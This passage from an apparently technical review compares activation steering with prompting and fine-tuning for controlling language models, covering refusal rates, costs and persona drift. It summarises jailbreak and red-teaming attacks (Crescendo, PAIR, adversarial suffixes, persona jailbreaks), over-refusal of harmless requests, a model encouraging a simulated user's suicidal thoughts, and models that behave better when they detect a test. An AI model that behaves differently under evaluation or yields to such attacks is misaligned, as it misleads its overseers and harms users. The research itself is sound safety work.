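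| Amount added | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The vector moves both groups by the same amount, so they overlap as much as before, and the model handles six of the eight requests correctly at every strength. Only a method that treats the two groups differently can lower both error rates. Prompting and fine-tuning can do this in principle, because their effect depends on the input.

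In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in seven chat models, using 450 harmful requests from Sorry-Bench and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table gives both error rates in percent without steering, with a refusal vector added on every request, and with conditional steering, which adds the vector only to some requests. The last two rows are models that Meta trained for safety, which Lee and colleagues ran without steering for reference.

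| Model | Harmful answered: no steering | Always | Conditional | Harmless refused: no steering | Always | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 54.2 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 53.8 | 22.9 | 30.2 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 46.9 | 6.7 | 13.8 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 64.2 | 0.7 | 11.8 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 80.7 | 2.0 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
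| Qwen 1.5 32B | 19.3 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 74.2 | 0.9 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | – | – | 2.0 | – | – |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 11.6 | – | – | 3.0 | – | – |

When harmful requests are rare, a model that refuses nearly everything mostly refuses harmless requests. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests to Hermes 2 Pro are harmful. Without steering, the model answers about 8 of them and refuses about 10 of the 990 harmless requests. With the refusal vector always on, it answers almost none of the harmful requests but refuses about 909 harmless ones. With conditional steering, it answers about 2 harmful requests and refuses about 24 harmless ones.

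### Checking the prompt before steering

Conditional activation steering uses two vectors: an ordinary refusal vector v and a condition vector c that represents harmful prompts. To compute v, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a willing answer ("Sure! Let me") and took the main direction of variation in the activations at those openings. They computed c in a similar way from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and as many harmless instructions, averaging the activations over each prompt's tokens.

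While the model reads a new prompt, the program takes the activation h at one chosen layer, projects it onto c, and computes the cosine similarity s between h and the projection:

proj = (h·c / c·c) c, s = cos(h, proj)

If s passes a threshold θ, the program adds αv at several chosen layers for every token of the answer. Otherwise it adds nothing. Suppose c = (1, 0), θ = 0.5 and the rule is to steer when s is above θ. A prompt with h = (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and s = 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6, so the program adds the refusal vector. A prompt with h = (5, 12) has the projection (5, 0) and s = 25 / (13 × 5) = 0.38, so the program doesn't add it.

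The check works like a simple probe. A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it. For Hermes 2 Pro, the resulting rule was to steer when the similarity s at layer 7 was below 0.048. The implementation also passes the projection through the function tanh, which Lee and colleagues found made the similarity more predictable.

Once the refusal vector is strong enough, most of the remaining errors come from the check that decides when to apply it. Hermes 2 Pro refused 19.3% of harmful requests without steering, 98.0% with the vector always on and 83.3% with the check. If the model refuses at its unsteered rate when the check doesn't fire, the check fired on about (83.3 − 19.3) / (98.0 − 19.3) = 81% of harmful requests and, by the same calculation, about 1.5% of harmless ones.

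This was a fairly easy test of the check because the harmless requests came from the same collection as those used to build the condition vector, and few of them resemble harmful requests. Harmless questions that contain alarming words would be a harder test.

Six of the seven conditionally steered models answered fewer harmful requests than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and only one answered fewer than Llama 2 13B Chat. Lee and colleagues conclude that the method matches or exceeds safety-trained models. But the two Llama models differ from the steered ones, and Meta may have trained them on different definitions of harm, so these results don't show what safety fine-tuning would have done for a steered model such as Hermes 2 Pro. A direct comparison would apply safety fine-tuning to one copy of a model and steering to another.

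Lee and colleagues also built condition vectors for narrower subjects, such as hate speech, legal opinions and health advice. Developers can combine these into rules, such as refusing any prompt that concerns hate speech or legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one subject, as a health assistant might need. The model also refused four kinds of off-topic request that the condition vectors had not covered. Restricting the model to one subject worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the rest, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions. In this test, conditional steering refused off-topic requests more reliably than a prompt did for most subjects. The prompt was a simple instruction to answer one subject and refuse the others, with results averaged over subjects, so a better prompt might have closed the gap.

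### A refusal feature and a system prompt

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed comparison of steering with a system prompt. They steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model that had already undergone extensive safety training, so its error rates without steering indicate the errors that fine-tuning alone had not fixed.

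To find a refusal feature, researchers asked the model for a manual on making a firebomb and listed the 52 sparse autoencoder features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 in turn, tested it on 250 prompts, and chose the one that most increased refusals of harmful requests. The system prompt instructed the model to be responsible, avoid harmful or misleading content, and stop engaging with users who kept pressing it to break its safety instructions.

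Two tests measured refusal. Wild Guard includes harmful requests disguised as hypothetical scenarios or role play, as well as harmless prompts, some in a similar style. XSTest has plainly harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The table gives error rates on these tests and accuracy on two general benchmarks, all in percent.

| Method | Wild Guard: harmful answered | Wild Guard: harmless refused | XSTest: harmful answered | XSTest: harmless refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
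|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 41.7 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 30.5 | 18.1 | 3.5 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 9.4 | 40.6 | 8.0 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 4.0 | 68.4 | 6.0 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Clamped to 12, flagged prompts only | 14.1 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 22.0 | 66.2 | 84.7 |

On Wild Guard, the system prompt and clamping the feature to 10 both added about one point of wrong refusals for each point of harmful answers they removed. The prompt reduced harmful answers by 11 points and increased wrong refusals by 12, while the feature reduced harmful answers by 32 and increased wrong refusals by 35. Clamping the feature to 12 reduced harmful answers by only 5 more points and increased wrong refusals by another 28. On XSTest, where the unsteered model already refused most harmful requests, both methods mainly added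 wrong refusals, and the prompt added more.

The two methods differ most in their effect on general ability. The system prompt changed MMLU and GSM8K scores by a point or less, while steering with the feature at 12 cut MMLU by 33 points and GSM8K by 47. O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the steered model refusing a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the loss. The model gave wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often. Amplifying a philosophy feature lowered scores by a similar or greater amount, so the problem isn't specific to refusal.

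Llama 3.1 8B Instruct behaved similarly, with a very narrow range of useful strengths. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the clamp on the model's better refusal feature from 2 to 3, the share of harmful Wild Guard requests that the model answered fell from 23.5% to 17.8%, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76.6% to 7.1%.

The comparison favors steering in some ways, because the researchers tried 52 features and several strengths but only one prompt, and they chose the feature on a sample of the Wild Guard test itself. With a milder or more precise prompt, the model might have refused fewer harmless requests. Strengthening a prompt has drawbacks too. When the researchers made some attention heads weigh the system prompt more heavily, the model answered only 8.4% of harmful Wild Guard requests but refused 56.4% of harmless ones, and its MMLU accuracy fell to 56.3%.

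For the last row of the table, a separate 7-billion-weight classifier read each prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues steered only if it flagged the prompt as unsafe. This version beat the system prompt on both Wild Guard error rates and kept nearly all of the model's general ability. The result is probably somewhat optimistic, since the makers of Wild Guard had trained the classifier for this kind of task, and the same classifier judged which Wild Guard answers were refusals. The system prompt, unlike steering, also applied to every request, including harmless ones.

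A developer with a good classifier may not need steering, though. The program could send a fixed refusal whenever the classifier flags a prompt. Unflagged prompts would get the same treatment as under conditional steering, and every flagged prompt would be refused, so no more harmful requests would get through than with conditional steering. Lee and colleagues' check could trigger a fixed refusal in the same way. Steering might still help with borderline prompts, because it can push the model toward caution while leaving it free to answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using it when the classifier is uncertain.

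### Requests designed to get past refusals

Users can argue with a system prompt, and in the RePS experiments steering vectors held up better than system prompts when users tried to override a rule. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) also favors steering for safety, arguing that prompts need expert wording and are sensitive to small changes, whereas steering acts directly on the model's computation. Its method, steering target atoms, uses an SAE to separate an activation into components and edits only those tied to the wanted behavior. For a fair comparison, the paper converts prompts into steering edits. This tests whether the same content works better as an edit than as text, but not whether a better-written prompt would work as well as the edit.

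O'Brien and colleagues' results on persistent attackers are hard to interpret. In the Crescendo test, another language model starts with innocent questions and moves gradually toward a harmful one over up to ten turns. Averaged over five topics, the attack succeeded 55.9% of the time without control, 29.4% with the system prompt, 42.7% with the feature clamped to 10, and 32.6% with it clamped to 12. But in a second set of runs, apparently with the same system prompt, the attack succeeded 71.2% of the time. The gap between the two system-prompt results is larger than any difference between the methods, so these results can't be used to rank prompting and steering. O'Brien and colleagues think the LLM judge may be partly responsible.

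Some attacks append an automatically generated string to a request. Steering with two refusal features clamped to 5 reduced their success rate from 53.8% to 8.0%. MMLU accuracy fell by less than 5 points, and GSM8K accuracy didn't fall. However, the strings had been generated against the unsteered model, so an attacker who could run the steered model might find better ones. The test also didn't compare steering with a system prompt or measure how often the steered model refused harmless requests.

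PAIR, an attack that adapts to the steered model, was harder to stop. In this attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites its request using feedback on the previous attempt. It succeeded 91.4% of the time without steering, 82.0% with a single feature clamped to 6, and 10.0% with the feature clamped to 12. At 12, however, Phi-3 Mini lost more than half of its arithmetic accuracy.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) found that steering a few tokens beat a short, untuned prompt on refusals, but they also did not report how many harmless requests the model refused.

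### Side effects on other safety behaviors

Steering one safety behavior can change others. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured this in their benchmark *SteeringSafety* (also known as SteeringControl), using 18 datasets with Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered each model on refusal, hallucination or social bias, using five kinds of steering vector, and tested it on the benchmark's other behaviors.

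The benchmark summarizes the unintended changes in one number, which it calls entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (score with steering − score without)²)

The average covers all datasets outside the target behavior. If three scores change by 2, 2 and −14 points, entanglement is √((4 + 4 + 196) / 3) ≈ 8.2 points. This is higher than the average size of the changes, 6 points, because squaring gives large changes more weight. Squaring also counts an improvement as much as an equal loss, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse.

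Social behaviors such as sycophancy were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%. Answers to moral and political questions also changed a lot, in inconsistent directions. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. On Llama, two vectors that both reduced unsupported claims had opposite effects on a second kind of hallucination, in which the model contradicts text supplied in the prompt.

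Scores on reasoning tests moved by less than 2%, far less than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering for refusal and hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. Their main reasoning tests were also multiple-choice questions, where errors have less chance to build up than in long solutions.

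The access that steering requires also lets a user weaken a model's refusals, and Siu and colleagues steered refusal only in this direction. They didn't try to strengthen it because a refusal vector tends to make a model refuse everything, and because their models already answered less than 5% of the harmful requests. But Lee and colleagues' results show that steering can strengthen refusal without making a model refuse ordinary harmless requests. The low answer rate also depends on the test, since Siu and colleagues kept only unmistakably harmful requests, and Phi-3 Mini answered 42% of the harmful prompts in Wild Guard. Because Siu and colleagues' benchmark only weakens refusal, it doesn't show how a vector that strengthens refusal would affect the other behaviors.

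The benchmark has no prompting or fine-tuning baseline either. Training also has side effects. Siu and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can weaken a model's safety and that training on human preferences can make it more sycophantic. No one has measured how large these effects are compared with those of steering.

Adding a check like Lee and colleagues' usually reduced entanglement compared with unfiltered steering, at similar or better effectiveness. The check worked poorly for bias because the prompts in the bias tests resemble ordinary instructions, so it triggered when it shouldn't have. Even with the check, Llama answered more harmful requests, gave more biased answers and did worse on moral questions when Siu and colleagues steered it to stop contradicting its source text.

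## Data, computing and deployment costs

A check that decides when to steer runs on every request, which adds to the computing needed to operate the model. The methods also take different amounts of resources to build. Suppose a developer wants Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two models tested in *AxBench*, to mention baseball in its answers.

### Training data

A written instruction requires no examples. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the instructions for *AxBench*, cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so one instruction of about 100 tokens cost less than a hundredth of a cent. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) still counts using a model to write instructions as a hidden cost, mainly because the method then depends on a second, more capable model. A developer can avoid this dependence by writing the instruction by hand.

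Wu and colleagues report that the 144 examples for a DiffMean or ReFT-r1 vector cost about 0.8 cents per concept. Fine-tuning used only the 72 positive examples. The 0.8 cents pays for machine-written text that nobody checks. A person who spent one minute checking each of the 144 examples would need almost two and a half hours, which would cost far more than the text.

It is unclear whether steering vectors or LoRA gain more from extra data, because none of the studies discussed here trains both on the same 10, 100 and 1,000 examples. Wu and colleagues varied the number of examples for ReFT-r1 from 6 to 144 on ten concepts. Steering scores improved at first and then leveled off, so fewer than 144 examples may be enough. LoRA trains many more parameters, so its scores might level off later, but that is a guess.

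### Parameters

A steering vector for Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, the same as an activation. The size of a LoRA adapter (the trained matrices B and A) depends on its rank and on which weight matrices it changes. Wu and colleagues applied LoRA to the matrix that combines the outputs of a layer's attention heads. In Gemma 2 9B, this matrix has 4,096 inputs and 3,584 outputs, so a LoRA of rank r adds r × (4,096 + 3,584) parameters per layer. The table uses rank 4 at four layers for both LoRA and LoReFT, as in the RePS experiments.

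| What the developer stores | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 3,584 | 3,584 |
| LoReFT | 4 × (2 × 4 × 3,584 + 4) | 114,704 |
| LoRA | 4 × 4 × (4,096 + 3,584) | 122,880 |
| SAE with 131,072 features | 2 × 131,072 × 3,584 | about 940 million |
| Fully fine-tuned copy | all weights | about 9 billion |

At two bytes per number, the vector takes 7 kilobytes, the LoRA adapter about 250 kilobytes and the full copy about 18 gigabytes. The difference between the vector and the adapter rarely matters when controlling a single behavior, since both are tiny compared with the model.

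The SAE is large because it has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix, whose shapes Jørgensen and Hansen give. Steering with one feature uses only part of it. Adding the feature's direction takes one row of the decoder, which is again 3,584 numbers. Clamping the feature also takes one column of the encoder, to compute the feature's current value.

### Setup

Writing a prompt takes minutes, though finding a good one takes longer. Computing a DiffMean vector requires running the 144 examples, about 17,000 tokens in all, through only Gemma's layers up to the steered one. This is quick because a GPU processes many tokens at once.

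Finding the steering strength takes more work than computing the vector. The *AxBench* search generates 140 answers of up to 128 tokens per concept. *Beyond Steering Vector* measured 57 milliseconds per generated token for Gemma 2 9B on an A100, a data-center GPU. At that speed, generating the answers one at a time takes up to about 17 minutes, and batching them takes much less. The judge then grades each answer three times, or 420 calls in all. If a call uses 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the grading costs about 5 cents, roughly six times as much as the training examples. Searching over layers as well as strengths multiplies both the generation time and the grading cost. Robertson and colleagues' 5,000 answers per concept would take about 10 hours to generate one at a time at the same speed, if each had 128 tokens.

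Some steering methods must also locate the right attention heads before computing a vector, as Feng and colleagues point out.

According to *Beyond Steering Vector*, training a ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion arithmetic operations per concept. One data-center GPU can do that in seconds to minutes. Training a LoRA for one concept is a similar job, with only 72 short examples. For both methods, choosing the training settings takes more computing than the training itself. Wu and colleagues list 30 combinations of settings for LoRA on the 9B model (two batch sizes, five learning rates and three training lengths) and 192 for ReFT-r1. They tuned on 10 concepts and reused the chosen settings for all 500, so tuning would add much more computing per behavior for a developer with one behavior than for a developer with hundreds.

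Using an SAE makes sense only if the developer needs many concepts or someone else has already trained one. With Gemma Scope, the developer in this example would only have to find a baseball feature and check that it affects the output. For a model without a released SAE, it is probably cheaper to train vectors directly. Wu and colleagues built collections of DiffMean and ReFT-r1 vectors for 16,000 concepts, which matches the number of features in a small SAE. At their price per example, the 1.15 million training texts would cost less than $70.

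Another option is to train one large network that produces the edit from a written description. *Beyond Steering Vector* does this with FLAS, which has 255 million trained parameters for the 9B model. A new concept then requires no examples or search for a steering strength, but the model takes 39% longer to generate each token.

### What a prompt costs on every request

The instruction that GPT-4o-mini wrote for one number-formatting concept has about 90 words, or roughly 110 tokens. Requests in *AxBench* average about 18 tokens, so adding a 100-token prompt makes the input more than six times as long and uses a little over 1% of Gemma 2's 8,192-token context window. A long list of rules or worked examples would use much more.

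A longer prompt raises the total bill by a smaller percentage than it raises input costs, because output tokens cost more. At GPT-4o-mini's prices, a million requests with 18 input tokens and 128 output tokens each cost about $80. Adding 100 prompt tokens to each request raises the total to about $95. The same prompt adds a smaller percentage when requests and answers are longer.

Serving software can reduce the computation needed for a shared system prompt by caching its keys and values and reusing them in later requests. The prompt still takes up context, and the model still has to compare each new token's query with the prompt's keys.

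### What a vector costs on every request

In Gemma 2 9B, adding a vector at one layer takes 3,584 additions per token, which is negligible because the model performs at least one multiplication per token for each of its 9 billion weights. *Beyond Steering Vector* measured 57.0 milliseconds per generated token with a DiffMean vector and 57.2 without one, a difference well within measurement noise.

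Steering slows text generation because of the software used to run it. Production systems process many requests together and replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, without waiting for the CPU. Research tools for steering usually insert ordinary Python code between layers, which prevents this. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) compared two of these tools with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B increased the time between tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. The increase was 1.2% with the OrigaMI system, which builds the edit into the recorded sequence.

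Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, also added steering to vLLM. They measured its speed on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using vectors of zeros so that steering would not change the length of the answers. The table gives tokens per second for batches of requests.

| Setup | Up to 128 tokens | Up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One vector, one layer | 9,194 | 7,244 |
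| One vector, all 28 layers | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors, all 28 layers | 8,307 | 6,854 |
| pyreft (older tool), all layers | 1,454 | 653 |
| repeng (older tool), all layers | 639 | 317 |

Steering one layer with EasySteer reduced throughput by 10% for short answers and 4% for long ones. Even three vectors at every layer reduced it by no more than 19%, whereas the older tools reduced it by at least 85%. Some of that gap comes from how the tools group requests. The percentages are probably higher than they would be on a 9B model, because the extra operations take up a larger share of a small model's running time.

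Blum and colleagues tested nine kinds of edits and checks on larger models, with up to 123 billion weights, and throughput fell by 1.84% on average. These included conditional steering like Lee and colleagues', which added more overhead than reading a single layer and less than editing every layer. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, the COAST method reduced throughput by 0.9% to 4.0%. The methods' developers made all these measurements, and a less careful setup can slow a model much more. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports about 15 milliseconds per token with activation steering and 10 without, and the gap widened with larger batches. That paper proposes a competing method, which edits the stored keys and values once and adds almost no overhead afterward. PrOSV, which edits only four tokens, adds 37 times less computation than adding a vector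 at every token, according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*.

Running a whole SAE slows generation and takes up GPU memory, which a developer can avoid by adding a single decoder direction instead. In Blum and colleagues' tests, an SAE at one layer increased the average time between tokens by 3% to 9%, and SAEs at five layers increased it by 14% to 43%. On Llama 3.1 70B, five SAEs took up 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU. That left less memory for stored keys and values, so the system could handle about 35 requests at once instead of 50.

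A LoRA adapter costs nothing at run time once the developer merges it into the weights.

### Different requests in one batch

A service may need the baseball vector for one customer and no vector for the next, while the GPU processes tokens from both together. The edit then has to depend on which request a token belongs to:

hᵢ → hᵢ + sᵢαv

Here sᵢ is 1 if token i comes from a request that uses the vector and 0 otherwise. OrigaMI keeps one such bit for each combination of request and edit, and updates the bits before every step. It can also switch an edit off for all requests within microseconds, whereas doing this by restarting vLLM took 28 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B and interrupted service. Prompts avoid the problem because each request carries its own text. For LoRA, established systems such as Punica and S-LoRA choose an adapter for each request.

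Steering also interferes with caching. OrigaMI can't apply different edits to requests that share a cached beginning, probably because the stored keys and values above the edited layer already contain the vector's effect. Prefix Steering starts at the last prompt token, so it should leave the shared beginning unchanged, but Zhu and Zhu did not test this. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when vLLM discards stored values and later recomputes them, its steering code doesn't apply to the recomputed tokens. Part of a long answer could therefore lose its steering without any error message.

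### Access to activations

Prompting works through any interface that accepts text. LoRA requires the weights, or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service. Steering requires software that can change activations while the model runs, and the standard tools don't make this easy, even for open models. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) notes that the current vLLM package prevents most methods that modify internal states, and offers a plug-in to allow them. OrigaMI still needs someone to mark by hand where edits can be made in each new model architecture. It also lacks strict memory separation between edits, which Blum and colleagues say a production system would need.

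Providers of closed models rarely give customers access to activations, though they use activations themselves. Blum and colleagues cite Google's misuse detectors in its deployed Gemini models and Anthropic's tests of similar detectors on production traffic. A developer who pays for a closed model would therefore usually have to switch to an open model and host it to use steering. That is likely to cost far more than anything else in this example, and the open model may be less capable.

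### When the model changes

A steering vector fits one layer of one model, so after a model update the developer has to recompute the vector and search again for a steering strength. The developer can reuse the positive examples, but in the *AxBench* recipe the negative examples are the model's own answers, so the new model has to generate them again. A LoRA adapter also needs retraining because it is fitted to one model. The developer can reuse a prompt's text but still has to test it, since the new model may follow it differently.

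Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 vectors for the same concepts on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, then fitted a matrix and an offset to convert one model's vectors into the other's. On 500 concepts left out of the fit, vectors converted from the 2B model had a steering score of 0.541 on the 9B model, compared with 0.630 for vectors trained there. Conversion in the other direction gave 0.444, compared with 0.509. Converted vectors thus kept about 86% of the steering score. But fitting the conversion required vectors for thousands of concepts in both models, so training a new vector takes less work when only one behavior is needed.

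For the baseball example on Gemma 2 9B, the costs are as follows:

| Cost | Prompt | DiffMean vector | LoRA adapter | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None | 144 examples, under 1 cent | 72 examples, under half a cent | None if an SAE exists |
| Numbers stored | None | 3,584 | 122,880 at rank 4, four layers | 3,584 to add a direction |
| Setup | Write and test the wording | Average activations, search strengths | Tune settings and train | Find a working feature, search strengths |
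| Cost per request | About 100 input tokens, less with caching | About 1–10% lower throughput with suitable software | None if merged into the weights | Same as a vector if only one direction is added |
| Access needed | Text interface | Activations | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Activations |
| After a model update | Test again | Recompute and search again | Retrain | New SAE and new labels |

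## Where steering does what a prompt cannot, and how the methods combine

A developer who can already prompt a model has little reason to use steering, which requires access to the model's activations, unless it does something a better prompt would not. Researchers have reported such advantages in long conversations, in safety tests, in removing one persistent kind of output and in adjusting how strongly a behavior appears. Few of these reports compare steering with a carefully written prompt. Steering can also supplement a prompt or a fine-tuned model, in which case it only has to improve the combined result.

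### Drifting away from the assistant

Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, but a model can slip into another character during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged its activations over the answers in which it fully took on a role. The Assistant Axis is the difference

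v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation over the roles)

The position of an activation along v indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

Language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The model stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved far toward the other end when the user had emotional problems or pressed it about its own awareness. In one such conversation, Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

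"Drift" may be a misleading word for this, because the position of each answer depends mostly on what the user has just written. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next answer, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer moved from the previous one. After a prompt had turned Qwen into a broker of insider-trading tips, a few ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the assistant end.

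A reminder prompt placed next to the latest message might also pull the model back. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which models stopped playing a character assigned in the system prompt within a few turns, because they paid less and less attention to that prompt. Repeating the reminder at every turn would keep it close to the latest message but use more input tokens. In their main results, Lu and colleagues compare steering only with the model left alone.

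### Activation capping

Their remedy is activation capping, which edits an activation only if it lies too far from the assistant end. If v has length one and τ is the lowest position allowed, the edit is

h → h − min(h·v − τ, 0) v

Suppose v = (1, 0) and τ = 2. The activation (5, 3) has a position of 5, which is above τ, so it stays the same. The activation (0.5, 3) is 1.5 below τ, so the edit moves it to (2, 3). An ordinary steering vector of length 1.5 would have moved both.

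Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of answers, some in the default character and some in other roles. This is roughly where the average assistant answer lies. They capped every token at eight adjacent layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama because capping one layer had too little effect.

The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the character. Capping lowered the rate by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. A 60% cut from those starting rates would leave 26% to 35%, still far above the rate without a jailbreak. Scores on IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, did not fall overall, and some rose slightly.

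These results are for the best combination of layers and threshold, which Lu and colleagues picked by its performance on the same tests, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The results also measure resistance to jailbreaks, not drift. The evidence on long conversations is a few case studies in which Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping on. The capped models stopped endorsing delusions and suggested that isolated users talk to other people. That is encouraging, but nobody has counted how often it happens over many conversations.

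The threshold may also need adjusting for each language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen 3 32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. English was the only language in which the model's default activation lay above the English threshold. In the other 30, a cap set on English would change the model's ordinary state, most of all in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues did not measure the effect on answer quality.

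The steering direction transferred across languages better than the threshold did. On translated jailbreaks in nine languages, steering toward the assistant end lowered the share of answers that gave clear, useful help with a harmful request from 51.1% to 22.9%. A vector computed in the user's language outperformed the English one by only 1.8 percentage points at a strength of 0.25, and the difference was not statistically significant at other positive strengths. A developer might therefore use one vector for all languages and set a separate threshold for each.

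### Models that behave differently in tests

A safety test is informative only if the model acts as it would with real users. Some models behave better when the input resembles a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A prompt that says "This is a real conversation" may make the input look even more like a test, because real conversations rarely include such a statement. A steering vector avoids this problem because it adds no text.

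Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering can make a model behave during evaluation as it does in deployment, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They needed a model whose behavior outside tests they already knew, so they gave one extra training to write type hints, optional notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds, when it was being evaluated but not when it was deployed. When they steered it during evaluation, it wrote code more as it did in deployment, even when the input contained a cue that it had learned to associate with tests. They had computed the steering vector from the model before the extra training, so the vector could not depend on any knowledge of the type hints.

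A habit that researchers install on purpose may be easier to steer than one that emerges in ordinary training. A model may also notice the vector. Lu and colleagues mention research by Lindsey in which models could describe the content of patterns he had injected into their activations. Steering could also change the test result for an unrelated reason, such as general damage to the activations, and random vectors of the same length would help rule that out. But many of the usual objections to steering matter less in testing, because the company that tests a model usually has its weights and slower generation is acceptable in a test.

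### Suppressing one narrow output

Benchify, a software company, used a language model to write fuzz tests, which check a program by feeding it many generated inputs. It wanted the model to avoid regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, because tests that used ordinary text functions were less likely to raise false alarms. The model kept writing regular expressions anyway, and when the company reworded its long instructions to fix this, the model began to ignore other rules.

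Tilde Research addressed the problem in a 2024 case study with SAE features for regular expressions. The code removed a feature's direction from the activation only when that feature was active, so the edit changed few tokens, whereas a prompt is present for every request. According to the case study, this gave finer control than prompting and beat vectors from classifiers the researchers trained on their own examples.

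In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a thread on the Alignment Forum, Marks wrote that this would be the first known use of SAEs on a problem that came up outside research. He was surprised that steering beat rewording the prompt, since words can usually describe a behavior precisely. He guessed that the trouble came from too many instructions at once and would disappear with larger models, which follow detailed instructions better. He also wanted someone to confirm independently that no simple change to the system prompt worked, and he estimated about a 30% chance that the classifier vectors did worse through bad luck.

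Other commenters proposed a baseline that the researchers had not considered. A script can recognize regular expressions, so the program could discard any answer that contains one and generate another. If the model breaks a rule 10% of the time, this takes 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1 attempts on average. With 20 such rules that fail independently, it takes

1 / 0.9²⁰ ≈ 8.2 attempts

and cutting each failure rate to 1% would reduce this to about 1.2. Regenerating is thus a good solution for one rule and an expensive one for many, though 20 separate edits to the activations might also do more damage than one. It also needs a rule that a script can check. Benchify had not put the steering method into production when the researchers discussed it.

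The case may not generalize far, but a steering vector plausibly has an advantage when a long prompt already works apart from one fault.

### Adjusting the strength

A developer can set the steering strength to any number, but equal increases in strength don't produce equal changes in behavior. In the formula by Bigelow and colleagues, nearly all of the change happens in a narrow middle range of strengths.

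A higher steering strength can also change the kind of behavior. When Lu and colleagues prompted Qwen to act as a debugger and steered it slightly away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as a software developer with over ten years of experience. When they steered it further, it talked about praying to the god of the code. Llama and Gemma also turned mystical and theatrical at extreme strengths. Someone who wanted a somewhat more committed role-player would have to keep the strength well below that level.

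Several methods try to make steering strength easier to set. Heyman and Vandeputte set α during training to the score that a judge gave each example answer, so that a given strength should correspond to a given degree of the behavior. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that steering with an SAE feature at constant strength often made the model repeat a single word, so Xie let the strength decay from token to token. With a feature for reasoning, the effect resembled adding a guiding token to the text, which a developer could also do without steering. The number of tokens steered can also be adjusted. Zhu and Zhu worked out conditions under which a strong edit at one token has about the same effect on attention as a weaker edit at several.

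Prompts can also ask for different degrees of a trait, such as a slightly or an extremely formal answer. On the smallest model that Braun and colleagues tested, steering reached more extreme values than their three prompt wordings did. This is evidence that steering has a wider range, but not that it gives finer control. Testing for finer control would require asking each method for several intermediate levels and measuring how often it hits them.

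### Adding a vector to a system prompt

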